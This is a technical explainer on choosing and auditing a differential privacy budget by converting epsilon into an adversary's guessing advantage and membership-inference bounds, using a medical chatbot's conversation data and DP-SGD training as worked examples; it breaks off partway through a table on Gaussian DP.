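# Choosing and auditing a differential privacy budget by guessing advantage and accuracy loss, for AI training and evaluation data

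## What differential privacy promises, for which records and against whom

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. An algorithm meets the standard if every possible output is about as likely with one person's record in the data as without it, so a reader of the output can learn little that depends on that record. Most such algorithms add random noise to the true answer. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes that approach and is the journal version of the 2006 paper that founded the field. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have since deployed DP.

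Deleting names and other identifiers, the older way to protect people's records, repeatedly failed. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched a medical database without names to public voter rolls on gender, zip code and birth date, and identified the governor of Massachusetts. Near and Darais (2023) recount the case in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version. DP treats everything in a record as identifying, so no one has to sort fields into identifying and harmless ones.

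One number, epsilon (ε), mostly determines how strong the protection is. A small ε means strong privacy and a lot of noise. Anyone who uses differential privacy has to pick a value for ε, which is difficult.

### How small must epsilon be?

"How much epsilon is enough?" is a recurrent question, according to Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas (2020) in *Privacy-Preserving Directly-Follows Graphs*, and the answers differ by orders of magnitude. Near and Darais call ε ≤ 1 a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases, but note that many deployments use values up to 20. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) found that experimenters chose values from 0.01 to 7 with little justification. The twelve DP experts interviewed by Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) for *We Need a Standard* suggested values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of 4 or less common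 or ideal. One said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for data with many dimensions. Companies' choices vary more than academics', and according to *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025), companies disclose too little about them.

Some of this spread reflects value judgments about how much risk is acceptable, which depends on the data, the benefit and the recipients. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) treats the decision as a socio-political one that mathematics cannot settle. The same ε can also mean quite different things in different tasks, as a survey technique from the 1960s shows.

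A respondent facing an embarrassing yes/no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer according to the second flip. Someone whose true answer is yes then says yes three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. The ratio between those chances is 3, and ε is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, extends this method from two answers to 3,790 emoji. At the same ε, the respondent reports a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Reporting the true emoji three times in four requires an ε of about 9.3, which many would call reckless.

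Cyffers takes this as a reason not to panic about large values of ε. The comparison is a little generous, though, because a blind guesser gets the yes/no answer right half the time and the emoji almost never, so a 75% chance of the truth is a far bigger gain in the emoji case. Because ε doesn't account for this starting point, researchers convert it into guessing advantage, the improvement over what the adversary could already guess.

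### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one privacy unit. The unit is whatever the publisher has decided to protect, for instance a person or a single conversation. Two such datasets are neighbours. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's noise and require no assumptions about the data. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure" DP, and adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. The limit also applies to harmful outcomes. For example, if an insurer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a damaging conclusion about you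 from a release without your record, then at ε = 1 the chance is at most 2.7 in 1,000 with your record included.

"Differ in one unit" has two conventions. Under add/remove, D′ has one unit more or one fewer than D. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same size and one unit has different contents. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) gives the alternative names, unbounded and bounded DP respectively. A replacement is one removal followed by one addition, so a pure guarantee of ε under add/remove implies only a guarantee of 2ε under replace-one. A reader comparing two published values therefore needs to know which convention each one uses.

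Delta (δ) is slack in the guarantee, and it has to be tiny because the definition doesn't limit what an algorithm does within it. Near and Darais give the standard warning that an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record can still satisfy the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. They also suggest 10⁻⁵ as a reasonable δ when converting other forms of the guarantee into this one, where the danger is smaller because those forms rule out such algorithms. It would be a poor general default, because 10⁻⁵ is already 1/n for a dataset of 100,000 people. An expert whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed proposed 1/√n, which for 100,000 people would permit an algorithm that publishes about 316 full records on average.

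An algorithm whose ε bound fails with probability at most δ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but an algorithm can satisfy it without having that property. Many writers, de Fondeville among them, are therefore imprecise when they describe δ as the probability that the ε bound fails. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ.

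The definition also implies a property that practitioners constantly rely on, called post-processing. Nothing anyone does to the output can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the private data. The same bound holds if a publisher rounds a noisy figure, or if an attacker combines the figure with voter rolls or a dataset that does not exist yet. The bound covers only the noisy release, so it does not protect exact figures that the publisher releases from the same data.

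### What counts as one unit

In an invented example, the developer of a medical chatbot with 100,000 users wants to publish three things: counts of conversation topics, the chatbot's scores on 1,000 private questions from patients, and an existing language model that the developer has fine-tuned (trained further) on the chat logs.

For the topic counts, the protected unit could be a conversation or a user. Suppose one user has had 300 conversations about dialysis. A conversation-level guarantee hides whether any particular one of them took place, but it does not hide that the user is on dialysis, because the logs with and without all 300 conversations are not neighbours. OpenDP, which runs a registry of DP deployments, notes that taxi data protected at the level of single trips may still reveal roughly how many trips a person takes. It adds that protecting each account is not quite the same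 as protecting each person, since somebody who opens a new account for every ride gets little from a per-account guarantee.

Some publishers choose a unit in between. Damien Desfontaines, who keeps a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*, records that Apple learned new words from people's typing with ε = 16 and a unit of one user-day. A guarantee of that kind protects what someone does on a single day much more than what they do every day. Cyffers judges that after a few days the cumulative budget was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

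To protect whole users, the developer can cap contributions, for example by keeping five randomly chosen conversations per user. This turns a per-conversation guarantee into a per-user guarantee but requires more noise.

The test scores concern different people. The natural unit to protect is one question, or one patient if the same patient supplied several. If 40 patients wrote 25 questions each, a per-question guarantee protects none of them very well. The replace-one convention suits this case because the developer is willing to disclose that the test has 1,000 questions.

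The unit of protection is hardest to define for the fine-tuned model, where it might be a user, a conversation, or a token sequence (a stretch of text cut to a fixed length for training). DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, adds noise at every training step. In its basic form it protects one training example, and a long conversation may fill several. One of Dibia and colleagues' twelve experts complained that in this setting the unit is hard to describe "in human understandable terms", and seven said that people often overlook the unit altogether. The omission matters because a developer can report a much smaller ε for the same training run by analysing it per example instead of per user. An ε of 2 per token sequence may well protect a user who contributes many sequences less than an ε of 8 per user would. Near and Darais say that the unit is in many ways more important than ε.

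### Noise for a single count

Suppose 412 of the chatbot's users have asked about antidepressants, and an acquaintance of one user, Anna, knows that 411 of the others have. If the developer publishes the exact count, the acquaintance can subtract 411 from it and learn that Anna asked too.

The amount of noise needed to prevent this depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most it can change between neighbouring datasets. With the user as the unit, adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, which is also the average size of the error.

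The guarantee holds because, when the true count is c, the probability density of publishing a figure x is proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|). Suppose the developer publishes 415. That is 3 away from 412 (Anna asked) and 4 away from 411 (she did not), so the two densities are proportional to e^(−3ε) and e^(−4ε), and their ratio is e^ε, or 1.65 at ε = 0.5. Publishing 405 would give the same ratio in favour of 411. No published figure can give the acquaintance a larger ratio in either direction, because the distances to 411 and 412 never differ by more than 1.

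A statistic needs more noise if one user can change it by more. If the developer counts conversations instead of users, capped at five per user, the sensitivity is 5 and the noise scale at ε = 0.5 rises to 10. In a table of topics where each user can count towards up to three, removing a user changes the entries by at most 3 in total. Replacing a user can change them by 6, since three entries may fall and three others rise.

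The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a normal distribution instead, and measures sensitivity as the straight-line distance between two sets of answers rather than the sum of the changes, so it is often better for releasing many numbers at once. But for extreme outputs, the ratio of the two densities exceeds any fixed e^ε, so Gaussian noise can satisfy the definition only with a δ above zero.

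### Who is guessing, and what they want

DP guarantees hold against a strong adversary, who knows even more than Anna's acquaintance did. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this adversary who knows how the algorithm works, has every record except the target's, and holds a prior, which is a set of probabilities for what the missing record might contain. For the chatbot, this would be someone with the logs of 99,999 users. Such an adversary is unlikely in practice, but the assumption is useful because a bound that holds against them also holds against anyone who knows less. It also covers an attacker who planted some of the records, for example through fake accounts. However, the bound may greatly overstate the risk from a realistic attacker.

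Such an adversary might want to learn membership, meaning whether a known record was in the data. Membership in a general chatbot's data may be harmless to reveal, but if the chatbot serves only HIV patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. Learning membership is also the goal closest to the definition of differential privacy, which compares the data with and without the unit.

An adversary may already know that the target is in the data and want to learn an attribute, such as a diagnosis or an age. Elkoumy and colleagues describe a hospital that publishes a diagram of how patients move between treatments, with the times between steps. Only one patient went straight from treatment A to treatment D, so an analyst who knows who took that route can read that patient's length of stay from the diagram.

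An attacker's most ambitious goal is reconstruction, which means recovering the record itself or something close to it. Kulynych and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the guess's error, on a chosen measure, falls below a threshold. A paraphrase of Anna's conversation could qualify if it gets the medical facts right.

All these adversaries are readers of the release. The developer is not one of them, because in the usual set-up the developer holds the raw logs and adds the noise at the end. A thief who copies the logs gets all the raw data, whatever ε the developer chose. Under local DP, each user's device instead adds noise before sending anything, which generally reduces accuracy more.

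### What follows from general facts

A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off because of the study, but the study would have reached the same finding, and the premiums would have gone up, without this smoker's record. By the standard of DP, the smoker has therefore lost no privacy. Similarly, if the chatbot's topic counts show that people on a certain drug very often ask about suicidal thoughts, an employer may draw conclusions about a worker who takes the drug, even if that worker has never used the chatbot.

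DP limits what a reader could learn with a person's record in the data that they could not have learned without it. It allows other inferences about that person because a stricter rule would forbid most of statistics. An older ideal held that a release should not let anyone make a more confident inference about an individual, but Near and Darais report that later work showed this to be generally impossible for informative statistics. Pathiraja and Reiter base their measure of risk on the same comparison as DP, between what the adversary would believe if the person took part and if they did not.

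Guessing advantage instead compares the chance of a right guess before and after the release, so it could count learning a general fact as a privacy loss. Assuming a strong adversary mostly avoids this problem. An adversary who already has the other 99,999 records can work out from them that the drug is associated with suicidal thoughts. That fact is therefore part of the baseline, and what the release adds comes from the one missing record.

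A fact about a person can also survive the removal of their record because other people's records contain it. Near and Darais illustrate the promise of DP with an "off-grid" world in which the person lives in a remote cabin, unknown to anyone. The formal guarantee is weaker, because it considers only the removal of one unit from one dataset. If Anna's mother has also used the chatbot and asked it about Anna's depression, deleting Anna's record leaves her mother's conversations in place, and a user-level guarantee for Anna does not cover them. Her mother's own guarantee limits what those conversations can reveal, but if Anna's father, sister and two friends have asked about her as well, the protection for what they all told the chatbot is weaker than the stated ε suggests.

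## Converting epsilon into guessing advantage

Suppose Anna's acquaintance thinks there is a 10% chance that she asked the chatbot about antidepressants. The developer then publishes the noisy count at ε = 0.5, and the count favours "Anna asked" by a factor of 1.65, the most the guarantee allows. The acquaintance's odds rise from 1:9 to 1.65:9, so the probability rises from 10% to 15.5%. The guessing advantage (A) is the difference, 5.5 percentage points.

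The same calculation works for any fact about one record. Let p be the baseline, meaning the probability that the adversary gave to the true answer before the release. Let L₁ be the probability of the published result if the fact is true, and L₀ its probability if the fact is false (for continuous noise, these are densities). By Bayes' rule, the adversary's probability after the release is

posterior = p·L₁ / (p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀)

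Dividing the top and bottom by p·L₁ gives

posterior = 1 / (1 + (L₀/L₁)·(1 − p)/p)

The mechanism enters this formula only through the ratio L₀/L₁. If the two cases are neighbouring datasets, pure DP keeps the ratio at or above e^(−ε), and therefore

posterior ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)·(1 − p)/p)

Subtracting p from the right-hand side gives the largest possible A at that baseline. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, derive this bound from the definition of DP alone, so it holds for Laplace noise and for any other mechanism with a pure guarantee. (They write δ for the guessing advantage, which has nothing to do with the δ in (ε, δ)-DP.)

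A data holder usually wants to go the other way, from a tolerable A to the largest ε that respects it. Setting the posterior equal to p + A and solving for ε gives

ε = ln[ (p + A)/(1 − p − A) · (1 − p)/p ]

The largest allowable ε is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct guess after the release divided by the odds before it. With a baseline guessing probability of 20% and a cap of 10 percentage points on the increase, the odds may rise from 1/4 to 3/7, a factor of 1.71, so ε can be at most 0.54.

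Laud and Pankova also require that the adversary's belief in the truth not fall by more than A. When the probability of "yes" falls, the probability of "no" rises by the same amount, so the holder applies the formula a second time with 1 − p in place of p and keeps the smaller ε.

### The worst baseline

The holder rarely knows what an adversary believes, and different readers of the same release believe different things. The safe course is to use the baseline that demands the smallest ε. If p is close to 0, multiplying the odds by e^ε adds little in absolute terms. If p is close to 1, there is little room left to gain. The worst case lies in between, and setting the derivative of the last formula to zero locates it:

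(p + A)(1 − p − A) = p(1 − p)

For a positive A this holds only when p + A = 1 − p, which gives p = (1 − A)/2. The posterior is then (1 + A)/2, so in the worst case the adversary's belief starts below one half and ends equally far above it. Putting this baseline into the formula for ε gives

ε = 2 ln((1 + A)/(1 − A)), or equivalently A = tanh(ε/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. A cap of 10 points against every possible adversary requires ε ≤ 0.40.

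The coin-flip survey from the previous section, which has an ε of ln 3, reaches this bound. An interviewer who is 36.6% confident that a respondent's true answer is "yes" becomes 63.4% confident after hearing "yes", a gain of 26.8 percentage points, which equals tanh((ln 3)/4).

| ε | Worst baseline | Worst-case A | Worst-case membership advantage | A at a baseline of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
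| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.124 | 0.245 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.245 | 0.462 | 0.00017 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |

In the worst case, ε = 1 raises a belief from 38% to 62%. At ε = 8 the rise is from 1.8% to 98.2%, which is almost no protection for a person whose acquaintances already have a faint suspicion. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) gives a shortcut for small ε. The posterior is at most the baseline plus ε/4, so each 0.1 of ε adds at most 2.5 percentage points. This bound is accurate up to about ε = 1 and useless from ε = 4, where the bound on the gain reaches 100 points.

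For yes/no facts, the table can overstate how much a release improves an adversary's success rate. At ε = 1, an adversary who gives "yes" a probability of 38% would guess "no" before the release and "yes" after the worst-case release, and would expect to be right 62% of the time in both cases. Kulynych and colleagues define the baseline as the success rate of the best blind guess. By that definition, the worst yes/no case starts from 50%, and the gain is at most 23 points at ε = 1 and 50 points at ε = 8, compared with 24.5 and 96 in the table. The table is the better guide to what can happen to someone whose true answer is an unlikely "yes", such as a person with a rare illness.

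### Membership advantage is a different quantity

Papers on machine learning usually report the membership advantage, which is an attack's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It comes from a standard test in which a coin flip decides whether a record goes into the training data and the attacker guesses whether it was included. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, note that this advantage equals twice the attacker's gain in accuracy over 50%. At ε = 1 the attacker can be right at most 73.1% of the time, so the membership advantage is at most 0.462, or 0.231 in papers that define advantage as the gain over 50%.

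For pure DP, the bound on membership advantage is tanh(ε/2), and the bound on A over all baselines is tanh(ε/4). The first is about twice the second when ε is small, and both approach 1 as ε grows. An "advantage" of 0.46 corresponds to ε = 1 if it means membership advantage and ε = 2 if it means A, so converting a paper's reported advantage to ε requires checking which definition the paper uses.

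Older papers also used weaker bounds. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) proved that membership advantage is at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 this bound is 1.72, which is uninformative because an advantage cannot exceed 1. Thudi and colleagues recount that Erlingsson and colleagues lowered the bound at ε = 1 to 0.63, and Humphries and colleagues later lowered it to 0.46.

Humphries and colleagues' bound also covers guarantees with a δ above zero:

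membership advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the bound is tight, meaning that some attacks attain it in some cases. A δ of 10⁻⁵ barely changes the result. However, membership advantage is an average over all the algorithm's possible outputs, whereas the Bayes derivation above covers each output. When δ is above zero, the advantage from an extreme output can exceed any such per-output bound. Laud and Pankova suggest a cap on A that holds with a stated high probability, and assume an advantage of 1 in the remaining cases. For Gaussian noise, the full trade-off curve between an attack's two error rates gives a tighter bound on the average advantage.

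### Attributes cost more under add/remove

The derivation requires the two cases the adversary compares to be neighbours. Under the add/remove convention, they are neighbours when the adversary is guessing membership but not when the adversary is guessing an attribute. If the adversary knows Anna is in the data and wants to know whether her diagnosis is depression or epilepsy, the two datasets differ by a replacement. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so the privacy loss is bounded by 2ε instead of ε. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) proves the resulting bound of e^(2ε).

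To bound attribute guesses from a published add/remove ε, the holder therefore doubles ε before using the formulas. The worst-case A becomes tanh(ε/2), which is 46 points at a published ε of 1, instead of 24.5. If the published ε refers to replace-one neighbours, the holder doesn't need to double it.

Some releases protect an attribute at ε rather than 2ε. Changing Anna's record from "asked about antidepressants" to "did not ask" changes a single count by 1, just as deleting her record would, so Laplace noise scaled to that count protects the attribute at ε. In the table of topics, replacing a record can change the entries by twice as much as removing it, so the holder should plan for 2ε.

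The doubling also applies to the bound for a single output, but the bound on success averaged over all outputs is often much lower. For pure DP, a result from Kulynych and colleagues implies that this average is at most e^ε times the baseline under either convention. Suppose a user typed a four-digit code into a conversation, with all 10,000 codes equally likely. At an add/remove ε of 8, an attacker who sees the release guesses the code at most 30% of the time on average, but under the single-output bound, a particular release could still leave the attacker 99.9% sure of the right code. At the worst-case baseline, both bounds give the same maximum advantage over the baseline, tanh(ε/2), where ε is the add/remove value.

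### Rare facts

The last column of the table shows how much the baseline matters. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and the adversary knows nothing more, a release at ε = 1 adds about 0.02 percentage points to their belief that a particular patient has it, and a release at ε = 8 adds about 23 points. If the adversary started at 1.8%, a release at ε = 8 could add 96 points.

A small gain in percentage points can be a large relative increase. At ε = 1, the gain of 0.02 percentage points raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000. Few people would call a probability of 0.027% a disclosure, but an insurer who screens thousands of applicants and investigates the most likely few might care about the relative increase.

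Calibrating ε to a low baseline is risky. If a holder accepts a gain of 10 percentage points and assumes that every adversary starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly, the largest acceptable ε is 7.0. But a colleague who has noticed the patient's frequent hospital visits might start at 2.9%, and the same release could raise that to 97.1%. Population prevalence is the baseline for the adversary who knows least about the target, and relatives, employers and colleagues usually know more. Unless the holder can restrict who sees the release, the worst-case column is safer.

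### Numbers and combinations

An adversary who guesses that a user is 43 when the true age is 44 has succeeded for most purposes. Laud and Pankova count a numeric guess as correct if it falls within a chosen tolerance of the true value. They measure the adversary's advantage against the probability the adversary previously assigned to that interval.

They also measure the distance between neighbouring datasets in units of the attribute. If two datasets differ by d units in one person's value, the probability of any output may differ by a factor of up to e^(εd). Two possible values can lie as far apart as the attribute's whole range R, so the exponent in the Bayes bound becomes εR, and the formula for ε gains a divisor:

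ε = (1/R) · ln[ (p + A)/(1 − p − A) · (1 − p)/p ]

Suppose the chatbot's developer wants to publish the sum of its 100,000 users' ages, which lie between 18 and 98, and will let an adversary's chance of guessing any user's age within five years rise by 10 percentage points. If no adversary starts with more than a 20% chance, the logarithm is 0.54 as before, and dividing it by the 80-year range gives ε = 0.0067. Because ε is now measured per year of age, this value is less strict than it looks. The Laplace noise has a scale of about 148 years, which moves the average age by about half a day. Elkoumy and colleagues apply this attribute-level version of DP to hospital process data.

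For attributes with no natural upper limit, such as income, Laud and Pankova use a range that contains nearly all of the probability. The holder may also compare the true value only with alternatives within a shorter distance of it, which sometimes permits a larger ε when most plausible values lie close together.

A secret may also combine several attributes. Laud and Pankova give the example of a noisy count of female tabby cats, where half the cats are female and black is the most common colour, at 40%. If the adversary must guess both sex and colour, the baseline closest to the worst case is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, for a black cat of either sex. With guessing advantage capped at 10 percentage points, ε can be 0.54. If guessing either the sex or the colour is enough, the critical case is a tortoiseshell cat, with a baseline of 52.5%, and ε can be only 0.40. This is practically the worst-case value,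 so knowing the actual distribution allows almost no increase in ε here.

Multiplying the probabilities of sex and colour is valid only if the two are independent, as Laud and Pankova's theorems require. Consider a drug that 10% of users take and an illness that 10% of users have. If the two were independent, the baseline for guessing both would be 1%, and at ε = 1 the gain would be at most 1.7 points. If exactly the same users have both, because doctors prescribe the drug only for that illness, the baseline is 10% and the gain can reach 13 points. Treating the linked attributes as a single attribute solves this, but the holder then has to know or estimate their joint distribution. Dependence between different people's records is a separate problem that can weaken the guarantee itself.

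### Where the approach came from

*How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011) was the first of these papers to choose ε by comparing an adversary's beliefs before and after a release. In its example, four students have been absent for 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. Terry, the student with 10 absences, has been on academic probation. The school answers noisy queries about the other three students. The adversary knows how many days each student was absent, but not which student is missing from the data.

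There are four possible datasets, or "possible worlds", and the adversary starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. After a noisy answer, the probability of each world is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four. For n possible worlds and Laplace noise, Lee and Clifton bound it by

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−ε·Δv/Δf))

Here Δf is the sensitivity of the statistic, and Δv is the largest difference between its true values in any two worlds. When the baseline p is 1/n, (1 − p)/p equals n − 1, so this is the same Bayes bound with the exponent adjusted for the query.

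The school wants no world to have a probability above 1/3. Lee and Clifton's bound requires ε ≤ 0.383 for the mean number of absences, ε ≤ 0.338 for the mean school year, and ε ≤ 1.62 for the median number of absences. The median allows a larger ε because it takes only two values across the four worlds, 2 and 3 days, so even an exact answer would leave two students equally suspect. A direct calculation for the median permits an ε of about 2.8.

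If ε refers to replace-one neighbours, the definition of DP alone would give a limit of ln 1.5, or 0.41, for all three statistics. The limits for the two means are lower because Lee and Clifton compute sensitivity by removing a student, while two possible worlds differ by one student swapped for another.

With their method, the data holder chooses only the highest probability that an adversary may reach. But the holder must also know the values of everyone who might be in the data and calculate a new ε for each query. A hospital or an AI developer seldom has those values for people outside its dataset. Laud and Pankova's version removes both requirements, but it gives a stricter ε for queries like the median.

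### Letting the limit depend on the starting belief

A cap on the guessing advantage A treats a rise from 1% to 11% the same as one from 45% to 55%, although the first multiplies the probability by eleven. Kazan and Reiter let the data holder set a different limit for each prior probability by drawing a "risk profile", a curve that gives the largest acceptable ratio of posterior to prior. Each point on the curve implies a maximum ε, and the holder uses the smallest of these. The procedure doesn't use the confidential data, so it consumes no privacy budget.

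Kazan and Reiter split the baseline in two. Let m be the adversary's probability that the person is in the data, and q the probability that the person has the sensitive value if they are. The baseline is then mq, and under an add/remove guarantee

posterior/prior ≤ 1 / (mq + e^(−2ε)·m(1 − q) + e^(−ε)·(1 − m))

The three terms correspond to three possibilities: the person is in the data with the sensitive value, in the data with another value, or not in the data. The second term contains 2ε because its dataset differs from the first by a replacement.

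One of the paper's examples is a healthcare provider that counts patients with a particular cancer. Everyone in the data has the disease, so membership is the secret and q is 1. The provider accepts a large relative increase as long as the posterior stays below 25%. Above that level, the posterior can be at most three times the prior. The strictest case is a prior of 1/12, where tripling gives exactly 25%, and the resulting ε is 1.30. A provider that limited the increase to a factor of three at every prior, whatever the secret, would need ε = 0.55.

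The profile does not show how much this larger ε permits at priors above 1/3. A limit of "at most triple" has no effect at those priors, since three times the prior exceeds 1. The guarantee at ε = 1.30 still applies, but it allows a reader who starts at 34.3% to reach 65.7%, a gain of 31.4 points. A provider that expresses its profile in ratios should therefore also calculate A before choosing ε.

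Uncertainty about who took part can also justify a larger ε. Kazan and Reiter consider a survey whose holder accepts a posterior of up to 2.5% or three times the prior, whichever is greater. The holder can then set ε to 1.09 if the survey covers 5% of the region, and to 3.94 if it covers 0.05%. That reasoning fails for respondents who tell their friends they took part.

The holder can also use a cap on the plain difference between posterior and prior as its profile. For a cap of b, Kazan and Reiter obtain ε = ln((1 + b)/(1 − b)), half of Laud and Pankova's value. The values differ because Kazan and Reiter use a different convention, covering attribute guesses under add/remove neighbours. A cap of 10 percentage points (b = 0.1) therefore gives ε = 0.20 under Kazan and Reiter's formula and 0.40 under Laud and Pankova's.

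The result assumes that the adversary's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on whether the target is in the data or on the target's value. This always holds for a strong adversary but can fail for a weaker one, in which case general facts learned from the release can make the relative risk arbitrarily large.

### Comparing participants with non-participants

Pathiraja and Reiter (July 2026) keep the idea of a profile but measure risk by how participation changes the adversary's odds that a person has the sensitive value. Their measure is the odds if the person is in the data divided by the odds if the person is not. This odds ratio has a starting value before the release, and under an add/remove guarantee the release can multiply it by at most e^(2ε). For each starting value, the holder chooses the largest acceptable multiple, B, which gives ε = ½ ln B. The holder then uses the smallest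 of these ε values.

A case-control study, which recruits people with a disease and a similar number without it, illustrates this. The numbers come from a real genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants. In the example, the data holder picks equal numbers of patients and healthy controls, then draws the last participant at random from either group, so that someone who knows everyone else's status cannot deduce the last participant's by counting.

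About 0.125% of the population has Crohn's disease, but half of the participants do. For an adversary who knows both figures, the odds ratio before the release is about 800. An adversary who knows nothing about prevalence and assumes 50% for both groups starts with a ratio of 1. The holder in the example tolerates a doubling of the ratio when it starts at 1 and at most a fivefold increase when it starts high. These limits require ε ≤ 0.805 against the informed adversary and ε ≤ 0.347 against the naive one. The holder cannot choose which adversary it faces, so it uses 0.347.

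An adversary can still learn a lot from a release when the ratio is high. Pathiraja and Reiter justify the looser limit at high ratios by saying that such an adversary already has strong beliefs, which a release would hardly change. But in their own example, a ratio of 800 means that participants are far more likely than other people to have the disease, while the adversary's belief that any given participant has it is still 50%. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise that belief to 83%. At ε = 0.347 the odds can at most double, which raises it to 67%.

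Both gains are small compared with what the adversary learns from knowing that someone participated. Anyone who finds out that a neighbour is in the study can raise their estimate from 0.125% to 50% before the holder publishes any statistics, and adding noise to the statistics does not prevent that.

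## Getting a tighter estimate from the full trade-off curve

Applying the previous section's formulas to the published ε for Gaussian noise or DP-SGD will overstate the risk, often by a wide margin, because the formulas assume the least private algorithm that a given ε permits. They are more accurate for Laplace noise on a single count, which comes close to that worst case.

Suppose the chatbot's developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 to the count of users who asked about antidepressants. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this release has an ε of about 2. The formula for membership advantage gives an upper bound of 76 percentage points, but the best possible attack on this release has an advantage of only 20 points.

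### Why one (ε, δ) pair overstates the risk

A figure published with Gaussian noise can be weak or strong evidence, depending on the noise, and the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio L₁/L₀ measures its strength. If Anna did ask about antidepressants, this logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, which are 0.125 and 0.5 here. A typical release therefore multiplies the acquaintance's odds by about 1.1. The logarithm exceeds 2 in only about one release in 11,000. Because δ is so small, ε must be large enough to cover almost all of these rare cases.

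Someone who knows only the pair (ε, δ) cannot rule out an algorithm whose every output shifts the odds by the maximum factor, e^ε. The coin-flip survey is one such algorithm. At ε = 2, every release would shift the odds by a factor of about 7.4.

The same Gaussian release also satisfies many other pairs, such as ε = 1 with δ = 0.007, and ε = 0 with δ = 0.197. The complete set of pairs is its privacy profile. A developer who publishes only one pair leaves out the others, which would rule out the worst algorithms consistent with that pair.

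### Reading the curve

The trade-off curve f holds the same information as the full profile, in a form closer to an actual attack. An attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the data can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate, α, is how often the attacker flags an absent record, and the false negative rate is how often the attacker misses a present one. For each α, f(α) is the lowest false negative rate any attack can reach, so the true positive rate is at most 1 − f(α). An algorithm satisfies f-DP if no attack on any pair of neighbouring datasets does better than f allows.

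A single (ε, δ) pair guarantees only this curve:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}

Gaussian noise has a different one:

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP (μ-GDP) if it guarantees this curve. Attacking it is at least as hard as telling from one draw whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. For a count with sensitivity 1, μ is 1/σ.

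Anna's acquaintance knows that the true count is either 411 or 412. The best strategy is to choose a threshold and, if the published figure is above it, conclude that Anna asked. For a 10% false positive rate, the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above 411, which is 413.56 when σ is 2. If Anna asked, the figure exceeds this threshold 22% of the time. The formula gives the same answer, since μ = 0.5 and 1 − f(0.1) = Φ(0.5 − 1.28) = 0.22. The upper bound on this probability from the pair alone would be 74%.

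The gap widens as ε grows. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, analysed the DP-SGD settings of an image classifier that its developers had reported at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The full curve almost coincides with a Gaussian one at μ = 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, it limits the true positive rate to 61%, whereas the single pair would allow 99.95%. (An ε of exactly 8 would give 99.97%. The published figure matches ε = 7.45, the value that μ = 1.57 implies at this δ.)

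| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Worst-case membership advantage, from the pair | Worst-case membership advantage, from the curve | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.06% |
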